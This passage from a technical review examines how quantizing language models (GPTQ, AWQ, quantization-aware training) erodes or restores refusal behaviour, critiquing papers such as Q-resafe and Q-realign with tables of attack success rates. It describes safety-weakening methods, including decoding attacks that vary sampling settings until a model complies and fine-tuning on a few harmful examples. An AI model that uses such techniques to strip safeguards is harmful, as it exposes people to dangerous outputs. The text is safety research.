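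The experiment would also need a control that restores a different direction, one along which rounding moved the activations equally far. Simply adding the refusal direction would not be enough, because that also makes models refuse harmless requests and could hide a loss that had another cause. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B and Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B would be good subjects, since both became less safe while still writing without obvious problems.

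Two experiments come close to testing whether the refusal direction survives quantization. Varshney tested whether interventions based on the original model still work in quantized copies and scored 45,000 replies, but withheld the rates because nobody had checked the phrase-matching classifier against human judgment. *Silent Alarm* mentions that restoring the 16-bit weights in a few layers of a 4-bit model, chosen using the refusal direction, noticeably changed the model's behavior. But restoring any layer removes some rounding error, so that result needs a comparison with restoring the same number of randomly chosen layers.

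## Which quantization methods preserve refusal, and what does that show about the cause?

No common quantization method preserves refusal in every model. In Kaya's matched tests, for example, AWQ made one small model more compliant but barely changed another, while Q4_K_M had no significant effect on either.

These methods don't optimize for refusal, so several researchers have added a safety objective to the quantizer or kept the weights that seem important for safety at high precision. If this restores refusal, ordinary rounding may have been destroying safety tuning. But the repair may also have added refusals that the original model never made. We should suspect this if the repaired model refuses more often than its 16-bit original, or if it refuses more harmless requests.

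### What GPTQ and AWQ minimize

GPTQ rounds one layer at a time. Let W be the layer's weights, Ŵ the rounded weights, and X a matrix whose columns are the input vectors that the layer receives while the model reads the calibration text. GPTQ looks for a Ŵ that makes

‖(W − Ŵ)X‖²

small. This is the total squared change in the layer's outputs over the calibration text. Write E for W − Ŵ. The squared size of any matrix A is tr(AAᵀ), the sum of the diagonal entries of AAᵀ, so

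‖EX‖² = tr(EXXᵀEᵀ) = tr(E H Eᵀ), with H = XXᵀ.

The calibration text affects the objective only through H. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀHu is the sum of (u·x)² over all calibration tokens, or the energy of the text along u. A row of E that is an error of size a along u adds a²·uᵀHu to the objective. So if the text has 1% as much energy along one direction as along another, an error of the same size along the first adds 1% as much to the objective.

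Suppose the calibration text has an average energy of 100 per token along v and 1 along u. An error of 0.1 along v adds 0.1² × 100 = 1 to GPTQ's objective, while an error of 0.9 along u adds only 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, so minimizing the objective favors the error along u even though it is nine times larger. If a harmful prompt has an energy of 100 along both directions, the error along u produces a squared output error of 81, compared with 1 for the error along v.

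Plain rounding already gives each weight its smallest possible error, so GPTQ can't reduce the total weight error on the same grid. It can only reduce output errors on the calibration text by making some weight errors larger, and this may make outputs worse on text whose activations point in other directions.

AWQ protects channels instead of arbitrary directions. It scales up the weights of input channel c by a factor s_c and divides the activation to match, so a rounding error e changes the output by only e·x_c/s_c. The earlier formula for the noise variance becomes

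(Δ²/12)(x₁²/s₁² + x₂²/s₂² + …).

The diagonal entries of H are the x_c² terms summed over the calibration text. AWQ gives a larger factor s_c to channels with larger activations in that text. Doubling s_c cuts the channel's noise variance to a quarter, as long as the larger weights don't increase Δ. A channel with small activations in the calibration text gets little protection, even if harmful prompts activate it strongly.

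Both methods could weaken refusal if it depends on directions that the calibration text rarely uses, but they could also weaken any other skill that the text rarely exercises. Calibration also can't be the whole cause, because plain rounding uses no calibration text and still made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant in Kaya's tests.

### Harmful requests outside English

If quantization protects inputs less well when they differ from the calibration text, refusal should suffer more in languages missing from that text. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. It kept the original GPTQ and AWQ papers' calibration settings, which use mostly English text. The table gives the change in the share of safe replies, in percentage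 points, averaged over the three models.

| Method | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −1.4 | −7.4 | −9.0 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.4 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| FP8 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| LLM.int8() | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

The pattern fits the calibration explanation. GPTQ and AWQ damaged refusal much more in Korean and Arabic than in English, and GPTQ, which can move error into neglected directions, did the most damage. However, both use 4 bits and the other two methods use 8, so coarser rounding alone might explain the result. Testing a plain 4-bit build would show whether it does. Models also get less safety training in Korean and Arabic, so more of their refusals in those languages may be close decisions.

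In English, one GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B lost general ability but not refusal. Accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, but the rate of harmful replies on Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should decline, rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%.

Adding harmful requests and refusals to the calibration text may not help preserve refusal. In Chhabra and Khalili's pruning experiments, calibrating on refusals left the refusal direction further from the original than calibrating on ordinary instructions did. Running GPTQ twice on the same model, changing only the calibration text, would test whether the same is true of quantization.

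### When calibration data is also training data

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) appear to have run such a test in *Q-resafe*. They quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct by four methods, using three kinds of data to assist the process: ordinary conversations from UltraChat, ten examples that teach the model to obey every instruction, and ten harmful requests with harmful answers.

But three of the four methods also train the model on this data. AQLM adjusts the model after compressing it. LLM-QAT retrains all the weights with simulated rounding, and QLoRA trains small additional matrices on top of a quantized model. Fine-tuning on such data can weaken refusal even without rounding. The table shows the percentage of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat that succeeded.

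| Version | Ordinary chats | Obedience examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, trained on the same data | not reported | 68.2 | 50.0 |
| AQLM, 8-bit | 17.1 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| AQLM, 4-bit | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| LLM-QAT, 8-bit | 15.1 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 41.7 | 76.7 | 83.2 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

The attack success rate was 0.3% before any training or quantization. Training on ten harmful examples raised it to 50% in the 16-bit model, so much of the increase in the last column can be explained without rounding. The 16-bit figure for ordinary chats is missing, but we can compare the 8-bit and 4-bit models. A 4-bit step is 16 times larger than an 8-bit step, yet the 4-bit rates are only 0.6 to 1.8 points higher. Most of the increase must therefore come from something the two precisions share, most likely training.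 Rounding did matter at very low precision, where AQLM's rate on ordinary chats reached 28.6% at 3 bits and 40.1% at 2 bits.

AWQ needs no such training. Chen and colleagues report a 42.4% attack success rate for AWQ at 4 bits, measured under a decoding attack, which varies the settings for picking tokens until the model complies. The 16-bit model already complied 25.1% of the time under the same setting, so 25.1% is a better baseline than 0.3%. Averaged over the six settings they tested, the rates were as follows.

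| Model | 16-bit | AWQ, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.6% | 34.6% | 36.4% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 9.7% | 15.8% | 15.9% |

The 8-bit builds lost almost as much safety as the 4-bit ones, which rounding error does not easily explain. Chhabra and Khalili found that 8-bit AWQ left the refusal direction of Llama-2-7B almost unchanged, and Kaya's 8-bit builds showed no clear shift in behavior. A difference in software or prompt formatting between the 16-bit and AWQ runs could explain the pattern better, because it would affect the 8-bit and 4-bit builds about equally.

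### Retraining the quantized model

Chen and colleagues propose a repair, also called Q-resafe. For each prompt in a training set, the original model and the quantized model both generate a reply. DPO then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's reply to its own. Only the weights with the highest |w·∂L/∂w| change. Wei and colleagues used this score to find weights important to refusal. The method recalculates the scores every 1,000 steps and rounds the updates to the quantized format.

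Chen and colleagues varied what share of a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights the repair could change. MT-Bench measures the quality of replies to ordinary questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Share of weights open to change | Attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 |

Choosing which weights to repair saved computing time (1.2 GPU hours instead of 3.8 and 9.6) but added no safety. The repair worked best when it could change every weight, and ordinary DPO on the same data did equally well. DPO reduced attack success to 2.4% in a QLoRA build and 1.5% in an LLM-QAT build, compared with 2.4% and 1.6% for Q-resafe. The Q-resafe paper interprets the jump in the last row as proof that identifying safety-critical weights is essential, but that row is just the unrepaired model.

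The training prompts were ordinary conversations, so the preferred replies must have included few refusals. This makes it more plausible that the repair restored the original model's behavior instead of teaching new refusals. But the repair may have reversed the effects of earlier fine-tuning rather than rounding. The repaired model also scored higher on MT-Bench than the original's 6.65, so the training did more than restore what quantization had removed.

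When the training data was harmful, Q-resafe clearly did more than repair rounding damage. Attacks succeeded 80.3% of the time against a 16-bit Llama trained on 100 harmful examples, compared with 14.1% against the 4-bit Q-resafe model. The comparison is uneven because the 16-bit model was trained to imitate harmful answers, while Q-resafe replaces those answers with preferred replies from the original, safe model. Chen and colleagues also tested safety only on harmful requests, so their results don't show whether the repaired model refuses more harmless ones.

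### Keeping selected weights at 16 bits

Repairing a quantized model without training can't add new refusals, so it should be a better test of whether rounding destroyed the old ones. For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped DPO and kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average attack success rate under the six decoding settings fell from 36.4% to 25.0%, close to the original model's 24.6%.

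This result supports rounding as the cause, but not the idea that safety depends on a special set of weights. Q-resafe treats 60% of weights as critical by default. If that setting applied here, the "4-bit" model used an average of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight.

Protecting that many weights would help even if they were picked at random. If the errors are independent, keeping 60% of the weights exact removes about 60% of the noise variance, which reduces the standard deviation σ to 63% of its original value. A refusal whose margin was 2σ then has a margin of 3.2 times the new σ, and its chance of flipping falls from 2.3% to 0.08%. Researchers would have to compare protecting the chosen weights with protecting the same number of random ones to show that the chosen weights matter more.

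Critical Weight Protection, the method that Al Hakim and colleagues propose, also keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits. It scores each weight by

I_safe − β·I_gen,

where I_safe is the average squared gradient of the model's loss on harmful requests from AdvBench, and I_gen is the same quantity on ordinary instructions. They set β to 1 and added a similar score for social bias. The next table gives the share of safe replies on MultiJail.

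| Model | Language | 16-bit | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| | Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| | Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| | Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| | Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| | Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
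| | Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

Recovery of lost safety can't fully explain Llama's results. AWQ lowered the share of safe replies in Korean by 5.6 points, while protecting the weights raised it by 56.5. The protected model received no safety training, and most of its weights are identical to the original's. If protection only prevented damage, the share should have returned to its original level of about 15%.

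The additional safe replies must come from errors in the 40% of weights that the method still rounds, or from an unintended difference between the runs. Subtracting I_gen makes the first explanation more plausible, because it gives low scores to weights that matter a lot for ordinary instructions, and those weights lose precision first. A model that has become worse at helping in Korean may also be worse at helping with harmful requests. The judge had a separate category for nonsensical replies, so outright gibberish shouldn't have counted as safe.

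The English tests also suggest that the safety gains did not come from preserving safety-critical weights. On Do-Not-Answer, AWQ had not made Llama less safe, as its rate of harmful replies was 6.0%, compared with the original's 6.1%. Protecting 60% of the weights still lowered the rate to 4.3%, or to 3.8% when the weights were chosen by the Q-resafe score. Protecting only 20% by that score lowered it further, to 3.4%. If preserving safety-critical weights had caused these gains, preserving more of them should have helped more.

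The results from using finer scales for the KV cache are better evidence that rounding caused the losses, because that method doesn't select numbers for their effect on safety.

### Pushing away from the base model

If rounding erases safety tuning, a quantized chat model should drift back towards its base model, and preventing that drift should preserve safety. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, built this idea into a quantizer. Delta-Aware Quantization also uses the base model as a reference, but it compares weights, whereas this method compares predictions. Its loss is

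L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_q) − α·KL(p_base ‖ p_q),

where the three distributions are the next-token predictions of the chat model, the base model and the quantized model. Minimizing the first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model, and the minus sign pushes it away from the base model. The first term covers the 500 tokens that the chat model finds most probable. The second covers the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models.

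The method adjusts only the scalings and rotations applied before rounding, not the weights themselves. It needs only 128 samples of Wikipedia text and no safety data. Wee and colleagues also tested three ordinary objectives with the same samples and framework, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss function. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B with weights and activations at 4 bits.

| Version | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
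|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16-bit | 6.14 | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Chat model, 16-bit | 7.23 | 68.3% | 62.6% |
| Squared error | 8.37 | 62.2% | 57.2% |
| KL, all tokens | 8.28 | 62.3% | 58.0% |
| KL, top 500 tokens | 8.29 | 62.8% | 57.5% |
| KL, top 500 tokens, with the push | 8.41 | 62.7% | 60.1% |

Adding the push recovered 2.6 of the 5.1 points lost on SafetyBench, without safety data and with almost no change in MMLU. Of these repairs, this one gives the best evidence that information about the base model helps. The size of the gain is uncertain. The published result uses the best setting of α, 0.75, and other values between 0.1 and 1 gave scores between 58.1 and 59.0. In Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, the method beat the best ordinary quantizer by only 0.3 to 0.8 points.

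The table also gives little evidence that rounding damaged safety first. With the top-500 objective, MMLU fell by 5.5 points, to below the base model's score, while SafetyBench fell by 5.1 points and stayed well above the base model's. Plain rounding was far worse. It lowered SafetyBench to 37.5%, well below the base model's 50.3%, so a return to the base model would not explain that score.

SafetyBench is a weak test of refusal, as the abliterated Llama showed. Wee and colleagues also report that Qwen2-7B resisted harmful AdvBench requests better when quantized with their method than with competing methods.

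A more basic problem is that the loss rewards exaggerating whatever post-training changed, not just recovering it. When the quantized model matches the chat model exactly, the first term is at its minimum, but moving further from the base model still lowers the second term.

Suppose the only possible openings are "Sorry" and "Sure", and let q be the probability that the quantized model gives to "Sorry". If the chat model gives it 95% and the base model 50%, the loss with α = 0.75 is

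−0.575 ln q + 0.325 ln(1 − q) + a constant,

which keeps falling until q reaches 100%. (Wee and colleagues claim that the loss over all tokens with α = 1 is lowest when the quantized and chat models match, but in this example it also falls all the way to 100%. Perplexity exploded to 69,031 when they tried that version.)

The same effect could produce unnecessary refusals. If the chat model answers a harmless request that sounds dangerous with an opening "Sorry" 20% of the time, and the base model does so 5% of the time, the loss is lowest at q = 65%. The real method can't easily reach such values, because it adjusts few parameters and trains on Wikipedia. But neither SafetyBench nor AdvBench would detect an increase in unnecessary refusals, so the method also needs a test such as XSTest.

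### Quantization that adds refusal

A quantizer can even make a model refuse more than the 16-bit version it started from. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) weakened the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it on instruction data with up to 20% malicious examples. They then used 8-bit quantization of the weights and activations to make it safe again.

Q-realign begins with the original chat model, before the harmful training. For each layer, it fits a linear probe, w·h + b, that separates the activations h of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. It then quantizes the weakened model and learns the scales and the points at which to clip large weights. On harmless prompts, the objective is to reproduce the weakened model's outputs. On harmful prompts, it is to minimize

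ln(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

which falls as the quantized activation moves further onto the harmful side of the probe. The method needs harmful prompts but no examples of refusals.

| Model, trained with 10% malicious examples | Harmful replies, 16-bit | Harmful replies, Q-realign | Task accuracy, 16-bit | Task accuracy, Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
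| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |

Rounding did not contribute to the original loss of safety, but a quantizer with a safety objective still reversed most of it. So when a safety-aware quantizer outperforms an ordinary one, that is weak evidence that the ordinary one damaged the model's safety.

The result also shows how much a quantizer can affect refusal. Without clipping and rounding, the learned scales would cancel out exactly, so the improvement must come from the errors those steps introduce. Kaya found that the arrangement of these errors can accidentally raise or lower refusal, and Q-realign controls that arrangement deliberately. Since such limited changes could bring refusal back, the weakened model must have kept much of what it needed to refuse.

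Tan and colleagues compared Q-realign with other defences left in floating point, the best of which reduced Llama's harmful replies to 15.0%. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the safety objective from the effect of 8-bit rounding, though plain 8-bit rounding has usually changed refusal very little. The accuracy figures come from MMLU, which would hardly show whether the model refused more harmless requests that look harmful.

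### Training at the precision the model will use

Quantization-aware training could avoid the problem altogether. If rounding is simulated while a model learns to refuse, later rounding can't remove what it learned. NVIDIA's experiment with gpt-oss-20b supports this for unnecessary refusals. Simulating rounding during training preserved an improvement that was mostly lost when the model was rounded only after training.

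Simulated rounding doesn't preserve safety by itself. Chen and colleagues used it to train their LLM-QAT models on ordinary chats, with no safety objective, and attacks succeeded against the 4-bit version 16.9% of the time. NVIDIA's training taught the model when to refuse, so the simulated rounding protected the behavior that NVIDIA later measured.

Models released in a 4-bit format could also test this, but they have no obvious 16-bit counterpart. The 4-bit weights of gpt-oss-20b are the original, and comparing them with a different 16-bit model would mix the effect of precision with differences in training data and policy. A fair test would train the same base model on the same safety examples twice, once at 16 bits followed by rounding and once with simulated rounding throughout. If the second model refused more harmful requests but no more harmless ones, and scored no better on written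 maths and code, rounding after training would be the likely cause of the difference.
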